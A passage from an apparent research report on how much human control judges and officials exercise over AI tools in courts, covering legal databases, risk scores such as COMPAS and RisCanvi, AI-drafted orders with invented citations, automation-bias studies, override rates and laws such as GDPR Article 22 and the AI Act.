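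Missed judgments are still hard for a judge to notice, but the procedure is stable and known, so the court's staff can test for them, for example by searching for judgments that they know are in the database. Contini and colleagues therefore hold the court and its data centre accountable for whether the database is complete and unbiased, and judges accountable for their queries and what they do with the results. Sentenze Web passes because an office of the court can inspect the procedure, with only a small part left to the judge. That office has to pay people to label judgments and maintain the system.

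Smart Sentencing, a German research project, is less simple but offers more analysis. It is meant to show judges how courts across Germany have punished similar offences. Researchers classified details such as the offender's income, number of children and criminal record in a large number of judgments, and trained software to find the same details in new ones. Users can compare sentences for a type of case across courts, look at averages and open the judgments behind them.

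The project relies on judges to keep the database up to date. A judge uploads a decision, checks the classification the software proposes and corrects it if necessary, which should take a few minutes. Judgments with several defendants and several crimes are especially difficult for the software because it has to connect each detail to the right person and offence. The judge who wrote the decision is well placed to notice mistakes in these connections.

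However, this check covers only one judgment at a time. A judge who later looks up the usual sentence for burglary relies on classifications that many colleagues have confirmed, perhaps by different standards, and on software that selects the cases in ways the judge cannot see. If the software reports an average of 14 months from 30 cases, reading five of them will show whether those five resemble the case at hand, but not whether the software left out ten milder ones.

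Contini and colleagues also doubt that busy judges would do the checking, since it is an extra task and a judge in a hurry may confirm every proposal without checking it. They suggest that court sections check classifications together and that outside experts test the system before and during its use. Both remedies take time and money, which reduces the savings that made the tool attractive. The judge is accountable for both the classification they confirmed and any sentence they later base on the database, although they can fully check only the classification.

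In 2020 Contini raised another doubt about outside testing. He argued that AI systems keep changing as they learn, so a certificate soon describes an outdated version. This is less of a problem for systems that learn only before release and change only when the vendor updates them, as many current models do. A court could then insist on a fixed version and have each update tested before using it.

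### A score with nothing to compare it to

COMPAS, the American risk tool, combines a defendant's current offence and criminal history with the answers to its questionnaire. It compares this profile with groups of earlier offenders whose later conduct is known, and estimates risk from how those with similar characteristics behaved. The company that supplies the tool sets the weight of each factor. It typically also adjusts the scores to the local population if an agency wants this.

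A judge can check some of the information entered into the tool. If the form lists two earlier convictions and the file shows one, someone can correct the form and run the calculation again. But the judge has no way to work out whether the corrected answers should produce a score of 4 or 7.

Publishing the formula would only let the judge confirm the arithmetic. A defendant has no correct risk score in the way that a spoken word has a correct spelling, because the score describes a group. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people with a similar profile committed another crime. A defendant who does not reoffend would not prove the estimate wrong, and no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Contini and colleagues add that another tool with similar overall accuracy could rate the same person differently because it uses other factors or weights them differently.

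The supplier and the agency are better placed to test the tool, because they can compare scores with outcomes over thousands of cases. Such tests can reveal that a tool is unfair to a whole group, but a judge can learn little from them about an individual defendant. Users of RisCanvi, a risk tool in Catalan prisons, are in much the same position. The judge is nevertheless accountable for the detention order or the sentence, and Contini recommended caution with such tools until someone solves this problem.

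Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, two researchers at the company that developed COMPAS, reject part of this account. Contini and colleagues report that the two wrote in 2020 that the tool uses ordinary statistics, not machine learning, and that agencies have full access to the risk variables and the scoring process. Contini and colleagues reply that if even outside researchers disagree about what kind of system it is, judges without statistical training may well be unable to interpret it. The reply is reasonable, but the problem it describes depends on judges' skills as much as on the tool.

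Finnish courts have a recommendation system for drunk driving sentences that any judge can understand. Judges developed its non-binding guidelines, which use factors such as alcohol level, age and previous sentences to recommend a penalty. A judge can see what each factor contributed and why colleagues included it. Some judges still worried that the guidelines would restrict their discretion, which suggests that a recommendation can put pressure even on a judge who fully understands it.

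### What a judge can check in a generated draft

Contini and colleagues did not include generative drafting among their cases, and applying their criterion to it gives mixed results, because a single draft contains statements that need very different checks. Carnat cites courts in Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India that used ChatGPT for purposes ranging from research on coverage for autism therapy to child support calculations, which anyone can redo by hand.

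A citation is nearly as easy to check. It takes seconds to find out whether a case exists and perhaps a minute to compare a quotation with the original, although the judge has to read the case to know whether it supports the point. If a language model produces a citation from patterns in its training data, the judge has no input document to compare it with and has to use an independent source such as a legal database. The criterion of comparing output with input therefore needs a small amendment to allow such checks, or it would not cover drafting.

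Omissions are much harder to catch. A tenant might fight an eviction on three grounds: she paid the rent, the landlord agreed to a delay, and the notice arrived a day late. A tool summarises her 60-page filing and covers the first two accurately but drops the third, which might have won the case by itself. A judge who checks every sentence of the summary against the filing will find no mistake. To find the missing argument, the judge has to read all 60 pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

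Slant is even harder to check, because there may be no single correct version. "The tenant claims that she paid" and "the landlord has produced no record of a missed payment" can both be accurate, but they leave different impressions. Two careful judges who had read the whole file might disagree about which sentence belongs in the summary.

Fluent prose also makes errors harder to notice. Carnat points out that invented content in generated text still reads as fluent and plausible, and that people tend to credit conversational systems with expertise and reasoning. Together these make unwarranted trust more likely. A judge is more likely to recheck a garbled line in a transcript than a well-written paragraph about a nonexistent precedent.

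The order in which the judge and the tool work also matters. In a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, described by Carnat, Liu and Li observed judges making an initial decision, having a language model generate reasons for it, and revising those reasons before giving judgment. This is better than letting the tool go first, because the judge has at least formed a view of the case. But a model asked to justify a given result is unlikely to give much space to the best argument against it, so the judge may never see an objection that would have changed the outcome.

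Courts could borrow the Italian second screen for some of this. If the court sent a generated summary of the arguments to both sides before the hearing, the tenant's lawyer would spot the missing ground immediately, because she wrote it. Checking the summary would take each side perhaps half an hour. This would work less well for people without a lawyer, and a court could hardly circulate its draft reasons before deciding the case.

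### Two American orders and the checks that failed

In July 2025, two US federal judges removed rulings from the public record after lawyers found errors in them. Both judges' staff had used generative AI, and some of the errors were of the easiest kind to check.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals's court in New Jersey published an opinion denying CorMedix's request to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit. On 22 July, a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to the court about misstated case outcomes and fake quotations in the opinion, including some quotations attributed to the defendants, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In a letter that October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, without telling anyone, and against the policies of both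 the chambers and the law school.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July that paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who were not parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain, and cited declarations by four people who are not in the record. The state's lawyers raised the errors two days later, and the court replaced the order with a corrected version. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the case.

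The two judges gave these explanations after Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about the use of AI. Their accounts of what went wrong are almost identical. Every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but in each case someone published an early draft without this review. Both judges call it "a draft that should have never been docketed", meaning entered in the court's official record.

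Neither judge explained who had posted the draft or whether he had read it beforehand. If a ruling can take effect before the judge has read it, even the basic safeguard of requiring his approval is in doubt. The opposing lawyers checked the rulings instead. They had a strong incentive and knew the case well enough to recognise parties and quotations that did not belong in it, but they could check only after publication, when the Mississippi order was already in force.

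Both judges wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over the staff member's conduct, without saying what it was. They also changed their procedures. Neals put the chambers' previously oral ban on generative AI in writing and tightened the review of drafts. Other judges and law professors criticised the ban and told reporters that courts had more to gain from using the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The intern had also already broken the oral ban, so a written one, though harder to misunderstand, still needs to be backed by checks.

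Wingate concentrated on checking drafts. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff print all cited cases from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach them to the final draft. The printing requirement should catch invented precedents, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. It would do less to catch invented plaintiffs and witnesses, which were much of the problem in the original order.

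### What happened in 2026

The replacement order in Mississippi still cited a nonexistent case from another federal appeals court, although the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. On 22 October 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set aside the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate later granted and directed that a different judge take over the case. Robinson reports that the majority pointed to the fabrications in the first order, the nonexistent case in the second and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

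Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The teachers, students and parents who sued therefore lost their protection, although they had no part in the errors. It is hard to know how much of this was due to AI, since the alleged misreadings of precedent might have defeated the injunction anyway. Either way, the appeal court could act without having to establish how much the judge personally knew.

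In some state courts, the invented material came from the lawyers. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, reports that in June 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with a trial court order that contained an AI-generated error and had been drafted by the plaintiffs' attorney. American courts often ask one side to prepare an order for the judge to sign, and Berman notes that invented authorities in such orders are not new. Karabin (2025) describes an earlier Georgia ruling that relied on nonexistent cases and that the same appeals court later vacated.

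A California appeal court warned that judges must verify authorities before signing an order. In a dispute over a dog, a San Diego family court commissioner had approved an order that relied partly on two nonexistent cases a lawyer had cited. The appeal court fined the lawyer $5,000, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*.

A judge who signs an order like these may not know that an AI tool produced part of it. Contini and colleagues assume that the court introduced the tool and that the judge knows which text it produced, so a rule based on their criterion would miss these cases if it applied only to the court's own tools. The duty to check citations has to apply to every order the judge signs, regardless of who drafted it or how.

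### From a criterion to a threshold

For some tasks, the criterion directly gives a usable minimum of human control. Someone has to read dictated minutes before the judge signs them, and the parties should be able to object. Someone has to open every case that a draft cites. These checks have a right answer and take much less time than doing the work by hand.

For a search database, the criterion applies more to the court administration than to the judge, because the useful test is whether the database finds what it should. To rule out omissions from a generated summary, a judge would have to read nearly the whole file. A court might settle for less, such as a comparison by the parties, but it would then have to accept some omissions. For a risk score, the criterion sets no level of checking that a judge could meet. It supports either excluding the score from the decision or justifying its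 use on other grounds, such as tests on groups of defendants.

The more serious weakness, which the criterion shares with the CEPEJ charter, is that it concerns what a judge *can* check rather than what the judge does check. Both federal judges had clerks, legal databases and cite-checking software. By that measure they had excellent control over the citations, but they still issued rulings containing invented material. In Mississippi, an invented case remained even after the court made a correction because of earlier errors.

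Contini gives an older example that involves no AI. A PDF form for divorce cases in England contained a faulty formula that miscalculated the couple's net assets. The error affected 3,638 cases between April 2011 and January 2012 and again between April 2014 and December 2015. Courts could correct the 1,403 cases that were still open, but the other 2,235 had already closed. Anyone who redid the sum by hand could have found the mistake. According to Contini, people who use an official form don't imagine it could contain an error, so they concentrate on filling it in.

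A threshold therefore has to require someone to make the comparison and to leave some evidence of it. Wingate's stack of printed cases is a crude form of such evidence. A printout proves that someone found the case, though the clerk may have attached it to the draft without reading it.

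## How AI advice affects the decisions of judges and officials

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. A judge may compare a tool's output with the case file, have good reason to doubt it and still sign what the tool recommends. If judges are prone to this bias, giving them the final decision does little to protect people from bad recommendations. But judges can also reject good advice. Most of the evidence comes from studies of American courts, which have found that judges often depart from the tools' recommendations and show few signs of following them blindly.

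Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. They conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They chose the studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field, and did not try to find every one. Because they left out research on search and drafting tools, and most risk tools in use rely on fairly simple statistics, their conclusion may not hold for a judge who receives a persuasive draft from a language model.

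### Three questions about a risk tool

People who argue about risk tools often conflate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do on their own, and how its advice changes judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat them separately, because a good answer to one does not settle the others. For example, a tool that predicts better than judges will not improve their decisions if they ignore it.

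Y stands for what happens later, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. A tool predicts Y by applying a rule, f, to recorded facts, X, such as age and criminal history, so its prediction is f(X). The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts missing from the tool's data and ε stands for noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner in court. In the invented bail hearing, the man's earlier missed court date belongs to X and the hospital letter to U. A judge who departs from the score because of the letter is using better information than the tool had, while one who departs from it because the man seems likeable is probably reacting to noise.

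The tools predict reoffending better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A systematic review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at 0.73, a tool ranks about one such pair in four the wrong way round. Researchers also usually measure reoffending by arrests or convictions, which leave out unreported crimes.

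The comparison with judges is harder because the outcome is unknown for everyone they jailed. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by using bail cases that courts had randomly assigned to stricter and more lenient judges. They estimated that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In a simulation, their machine-learning model could have reduced crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9%.

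Those figures describe what might happen if courts followed a good model every time. But in 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor score that many American courts use, made more mistakes on its own than the judges did and recommended cash bail too readily. Judges who often departed from it may have been right to do so.

### What judges did with a score

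In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding bail. The economist Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from the state and reported in 2018 that the law had clearly changed how judges set bail, but had increased pretrial release only slightly. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime went up. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the law's effects from those of other changes in Kentucky at the time, but it suggests that requiring judges to consider a score has a limited effect on those used to deciding without one.

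In a 2024 study, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar decline in Virginia. The state had introduced a tool in 2003 that recommended alternatives to prison for some offenders, mainly to keep low-risk people out. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and its influence shrank over time. This is evidence against the common worry that judges will rely more on a tool the longer they use it.

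In Virginia, offenders' age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool's advice implied, while departures for black offenders tended towards longer ones. Judges who depart in this way are exercising control in the ordinary sense, but some of their departures may reflect the bias that supporters hoped the tool would reduce.

In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found more favourable results. The use of risk tools was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. In a court that used to jail half of all defendants, the first reduction would mean jailing about 39%, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi seem too dismissive when they call both reductions small. More than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution.

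The most rigorous evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. In each of 1,891 cases, they randomly chose whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Judges who had the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. However, measured by later offending, their decisions were too lenient or too strict about as often as those made without the score, across gender and race.

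Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reasonably conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. But the score could have had effects that the trial's comparison of error rates would miss. If it led a judge to correct 20 mistakes and make 20 new ones, the error rate would stay the same even though 40 people had a different outcome. The trial could also have missed a small net effect, because with half the cases in each group and an outcome that occurs in 30% of them, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to four percentage points.

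### Advice before and after a judgment

Laboratory experiments give researchers more control over what people see, but the participants are usually members of the public with no defendant in front of them. In a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and two colleagues, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another experiment that year, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better to follow it more often.

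In two experiments published in 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues had participants judge a series of defendants accused of various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Some participants saw the system's advice before making their own judgment and others saw it afterwards. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

This may help explain why the 7% in the earlier experiment was so low. Participants had already made their own prediction when they received the advice, so they could compare the two. A judge who sees the score at the top of the file before the hearing has no earlier view to compare it with. A court could address this by requiring judges to record a view before they see the score.

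Agudo and colleagues show that automation bias can occur in a task that resembles judging, but not how common it is among judges, who have training, hear from two opposing sides and may have to defend their decisions on appeal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in the American court studies, but this finding is about averages. A judge who usually departs from the score could still rely on it too much when busy, and research on automation bias suggests that workload affects how people respond to advice.

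### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Evidence from Catalonia seems at first to contradict the American studies. Catalan prisons have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, staff interview each prisoner every six months and assess a fixed set of risk factors. They enter the results into a program that returns a low, medium or high risk for each of five events: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of leave, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

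A short version of RisCanvi uses ten factors. Prisoners it marks as high risk, and all violent offenders, get the full version, which uses 43. In *RisCanvi*, an article for the Spanish newspaper El País, Pascual (2021) lists some of them, including education, impulsiveness, the criminal history of people close to the prisoner and the distance between home and prison. The weight of each factor depends on the prisoner's sex, age and nationality. The designers derived the formula from about 800 cases using ordinary regression, not machine learning.

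Several people handle the rating before it affects anyone's liberty. Psychologists, lawyers, social workers and educators enter the data. About 100 of the 750 people who worked with RisCanvi daily were validators, who decide whether the tool's risk level fits the data. The prison's treatment board uses the rating when proposing leave or parole, and any judge who must authorise the release receives it in a report. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, calls it the "centerpiece" of the process that leads to a parole petition and says it tends to be more lenient than prison officials.

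Officials describe the score's role more modestly. Jordi Camps, who was in charge of rehabilitation services at the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the result guides a decision without determining it. A prisoner with a high rating may still get out, perhaps for a shorter leave or with an electronic tag, and one with a low rating may have to stay. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) quotes a spokesperson for the Spanish prison administration, who calls an older score used in prisons elsewhere in Spain "just another tool" and says the decisive element is the study by the prison's technical team. These statements describe how officials want a score to be used, but a score can carry great weight in practice even if no rule gives it that weight.

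### Where the 5% figure comes from

*Automating (In)Justice* reports that staff change RisCanvi's results in fewer than 5% of cases. It summarizes an outside audit of the tool by Eticas, a company that examines algorithms. Eticas presents the figure as evidence that human intervention is missing, but does not explain how it arrived at that number.

Eticas probably did not measure the override rate directly in its audit. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that the auditors interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists, and used public data on 3,600 people released in 2015. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who heads Eticas, told Desmarais that there was "no inside data" on how people were handling the tool's suggestions. An accurate override rate would require such data.

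The Catalan government had given a similar figure before the audit. Camps told AlgorithmWatch that the tool's result matched the validators' "in 95% of cases, if not more". He told Pascual that staff changed the rating in only 1% of cases. Eticas may have relied on the first statement, though this is a guess. If it did, the number that critics use as evidence of missing control came from an official's assurance that the tool and the staff agreed.

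The gap between 1% and 5% matters. As of December 2024, 6,805 Catalan prisoners had been assessed. If each had one rating, staff would have changed about 68 ratings at 1% and 340 at 5%. Both figures concern changes to the risk rating, not decisions about release. A treatment board could recommend leave for many prisoners rated high-risk without changing any of their ratings.

Police officers in Spain seem to defer at a similar rate to VioGén, a tool that estimates the danger to victims of gender-based violence. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of another Eticas audit, officers leave 95% of its ratings unchanged. Judges may be less inclined to agree. A second summary by the institute describes a case in which a police risk tool had rated a woman's husband as low risk, but the judge who received the police report found that she was in great danger. One case proves little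 about judges in general, but it shows how a person can still control the outcome when officials at another stage rarely override the tool.

### Fear of blame and the present state of the tool

Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, attributes officials' rare departures from ratings more to career risk than to psychology. An official who grants leave despite a high rating takes the blame alone if the prisoner commits a crime, while one who follows a mistaken rating can point to the protocol. VioGén adds to this pressure because police officers must write an extra report when they disagree with it, which takes time that busy units do not have.

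Martínez Cristóbal makes a similar argument about the judges who supervise prison sentences, claiming that they defer almost completely to ratings because contradicting a high one takes reasons and considerable certainty. The article cites Alemán Aróstegui (2023) for this explanation. That study, *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, interviewed people who take part in these decisions. The explanation is plausible, and it matches the warning by CEPEJ's experts that departing from a prediction exposes a judge. But Martínez Cristóbal worked from documents, audits and theory, and did not compare decisions made with and without a rating, so the claim that judges defer almost completely goes beyond the evidence.

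Fear of blame would also push officials only towards detention. An official who releases someone with a high risk rating can be blamed if that person reoffends, but detaining someone with a low rating is fairly safe, because nobody will ever know whether the prisoner would have reoffended. A single override rate counts both kinds of departure together, so it could stay at 5% even if every override made the rating stricter.

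How staff use the ratings matters because the ratings are imperfect. Dribia, a data company, audited the tool for the Catalan government, and its *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) gives AUC values from 0.57 to 0.85, depending on the kind of event and the version of the tool. For reoffending in general, the full version had an AUC of 0.65. It gave a high rating to only 18.7% of the people who went on to reoffend, and to 6.4% of those who did not. Whoever set the cut-offs had prioritised not labelling harmless people as dangerous, and as a result most future reoffenders got a low or medium rating.

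Dribia found no serious discriminatory bias in the full version. It recommended a modern machine-learning model, or at least a review of the cut-offs. It also found that the software had no documentation and that the department relied on one consultant at an outside supplier to answer any question about it or make any change. This matters for accountability because even the department that owns the tool would struggle to explain a rating without help.

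The tool remains in use. In February 2025, the justice department was working on a recalibration that it expected to introduce that year, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). In research that Ara also reported, 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners who took part in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid rating at the time. Staff therefore had no current advice about them to follow or reject.

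The 2026 budget of the Generalitat de Catalunya, the Catalan government, still treats RisCanvi as a routine part of prison work. It reports that 82.3% of classified prisoners had a current rating in 2024 and sets a target of 80% for 2026. These indicators count prisoners with a current rating but don't measure whether anyone examined the ratings.

### What fifty reversals can mean

Even an exact override rate would not measure control. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Two judges each reverse 50, so both have an override rate of 5%. One reads the files closely and reverses only wrong recommendations, which leaves 50 errors. The other reverses 50 at random, which on average corrects 5 wrong recommendations and overturns 45 correct ones, leaving 100 − 5 + 45 = 140 errors.

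The table adds a judge who follows every recommendation and one who finds all 100 wrong ones but reverses 200 sound ones as well.

| Judge | Reversals | Wrong recommendations corrected | Sound recommendations spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverses only wrong ones | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reverses at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Catches every wrong one, but overreacts | 300 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

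The judge who reverses at random does more harm than the one who always follows the tool. The last judge overrides 30% of the recommendations, the same rate as in the Dane County trial, and leaves twice as many errors as the tool made. No judge could do better while reversing 300 of this tool's recommendations, because the tool made only 100 errors and at least 200 of the reversals would be mistakes. If the tool had made 400 errors, however, 300 well-chosen reversals would have left only 100.

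If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, r the share that the judge reverses, and q the share of those reversals that correct a wrong recommendation, the final error rate is e + r(1 − 2q). Reversals reduce errors only if q is greater than one half. The override rate is r alone, which is not enough to determine the final error rate or whether the judge's reversals reduced it.

Real judges seem to differ in much the same way. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied 62 American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Some made better decisions than the algorithm, and others made worse ones. The better judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before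 trial. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, the better judges had found useful information that the tool lacked, while the worse ones were reacting to noise. The sample is small, so this explanation is tentative.

The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which recommendations were wrong. It is easy to check a citation in a draft, but a prison would have far too few cases to evaluate one validator's changes to risk ratings.

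### Agreement and influence

The rare overrides in Catalonia are consistent with the modest effects in the United States, because people can nearly always agree with a tool that has little influence on their decisions. An override rate measures how often the final decision differs from the advice, while a trial like the one in Dane County compares decisions made with and without the advice.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that American judges would agree with a score in 68 of 100 cases without seeing it and in 70 after seeing it. Suppose also that Catalan validators would reach the tool's rating in 93 of 100 cases on their own and in 95 with the tool. The override rates would be 30% and 5%, but in both places the advice would have raised agreement by only two cases in 100. If the validators would have reached the tool's rating in only 60 cases on their own, the override rate would still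 be 5%, but the tool would have raised agreement by 35 cases. Camps and Eticas both give the rate of agreement when the tool is used, but neither gives what the rate would be without it.

That second number might be high for innocent reasons. The staff assess the risk factors themselves, so the rating partly reflects their own view of the prisoner. Castillo told Pascual that people who receive the same 43 items predict about as accurately as the algorithm. People and software that start from the same facts will often agree, although similar accuracy does not prove that they would give the same ratings. The cut-offs also make high ratings fairly rare, and a validator has little reason to dispute a low rating for a prisoner who has never caused trouble.

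There are worrying reasons too. Eticas reports that many of the professionals who use RisCanvi do not fully understand how it works. Galdon Clavell told Pascual in 2021 that if users are free to follow the software or not, some will approve whatever it produces. In the same article, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, an adviser on the ethics of algorithms, said that people hide behind an algorithm when it suits them and reject its suggestions when these do not fit their prejudices. People who do this could have any override rate.

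The American judges had the power to depart from the score and often used it. A control threshold that only guaranteed this power would have changed nothing in Kentucky, Virginia or Dane County, and it would have treated judges who reacted to noise the same as judges who noticed something important. If the aim is better decisions, the threshold has to depend on the judge's reasons for departing from the score, for example whether the judge can point to relevant information that the tool did not have, such as the hospital letter.

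The available figures for Catalonia do not show whether staff meet any sensible threshold. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be a mistake, because an official who has to reverse 5% of ratings can do so at random, which in the example above would have raised the number of errors from 100 to 140. The department would first have to find out how staff rate prisoners without seeing the tool's answer. Until then, a low override rate is a reason to investigate but cannot prove that a particular official failed to exercise control in a particular case.

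Changing how a tool scores people probably gives more control over outcomes than overriding individual ratings. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the design of RisCanvi, told Desmarais that those in charge can adjust its scoring to let more or fewer people out. If a new cut-off moved one prisoner in ten to a different risk level, it would change about 680 of the 6,805 ratings from December 2024, twice as many as staff would change at an override rate of 5%. A minimum level of human control required only of the validator or the judge would not cover decisions about scoring.

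## What current laws and court rules require of the human decision-maker

Most legal rules on AI-assisted decisions address the person who makes the final decision, but few specify how much that person must do. Some prohibit decisions made without human involvement. Others require that someone be able to step in, and many court guidelines make the judge responsible for the result. None of the main texts sets a numerical threshold for human control when a tool helps a judge decide. One way to compare these rules is to ask how each would treat a bail judge who signs whatever the tool recommends.

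### Decisions that nobody takes part in

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people keep some safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

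In criminal cases, Article 11 of a separate EU directive on law enforcement prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because someone in custody may not be able to consent freely.

Both rules depend on the word "solely", and so on what counts as human involvement. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. By this standard, a judge's signature alone would not take a detention order outside the rules. But the guidelines are not binding, and applying the standard would require someone to find out how the judge actually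 decided.

The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 extended Article 22 to those who produce scores for others. A lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score but not how it had weighed the underlying facts, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

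By the same reasoning, the bail tool's score would count as a decision if judges relied on it heavily, even though a judge signs every order. A law would then have to authorise producing the score and protect the defendant. These requirements would also apply to the people who choose the formula and the cut-offs. This is only an analogy so far, because the judgment concerned loans and the law enforcement directive is a separate, though similarly worded, text.

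Strong reliance would also be hard to prove. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Like the Catalan figures on RisCanvi, this rate of agreement does not show what the lenders would have done without the score.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Signing a decision without reviewing it would probably not count, but the consequences are fairly mild because the Act mostly permits solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on sensitive data. People must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it,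 contest it and obtain human intervention.

Data protection authorities in the EU can do little about a judge who breaks these rules. To protect judicial independence, the law bars them from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. A defendant who suspects that the judge merely approved a score would have to raise the issue on appeal or in a separate lawsuit.

### Limits on the use of a risk score

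In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed a case in which the judge had clearly taken part in the decision. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges involving a car that police linked to a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores, ruled out probation and sent him to prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret.

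The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but the score may not be the determining factor, and the judge must explain which other factors support the sentence. A report that contains a score must also include warnings, including that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies raise doubts about how such tools rate minority offenders.

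This goes further than a ban on solely automated decisions, because the judge needs reasons that would stand without the score. A bail judge whose only reason is a score of 7 out of 10 would fail the test. However, the test is easy to pass on paper. The trial judge in *Loomis* later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Most criminal files contain something that supports a severe decision, and a judge who has already seen a high score will probably find it. The warnings are also of limited help, because a judge cannot learn from them whether a particular score is too high or too low.

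Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, set stricter rules in Resolution 615 of March 2025. Courts may not base their reasoning on AI that evaluates people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending. They also may not use tools whose data and results no human can review, or whose results the user cannot change.

### Which court tools the AI Act covers

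The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, whether or not a decision is solely automated. Its strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that normally count as high-risk. The entry on justice, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems that courts use for help "in researching and interpreting facts and the law and in applying the law". Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, adds that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret the Act but do not create duties of their own.

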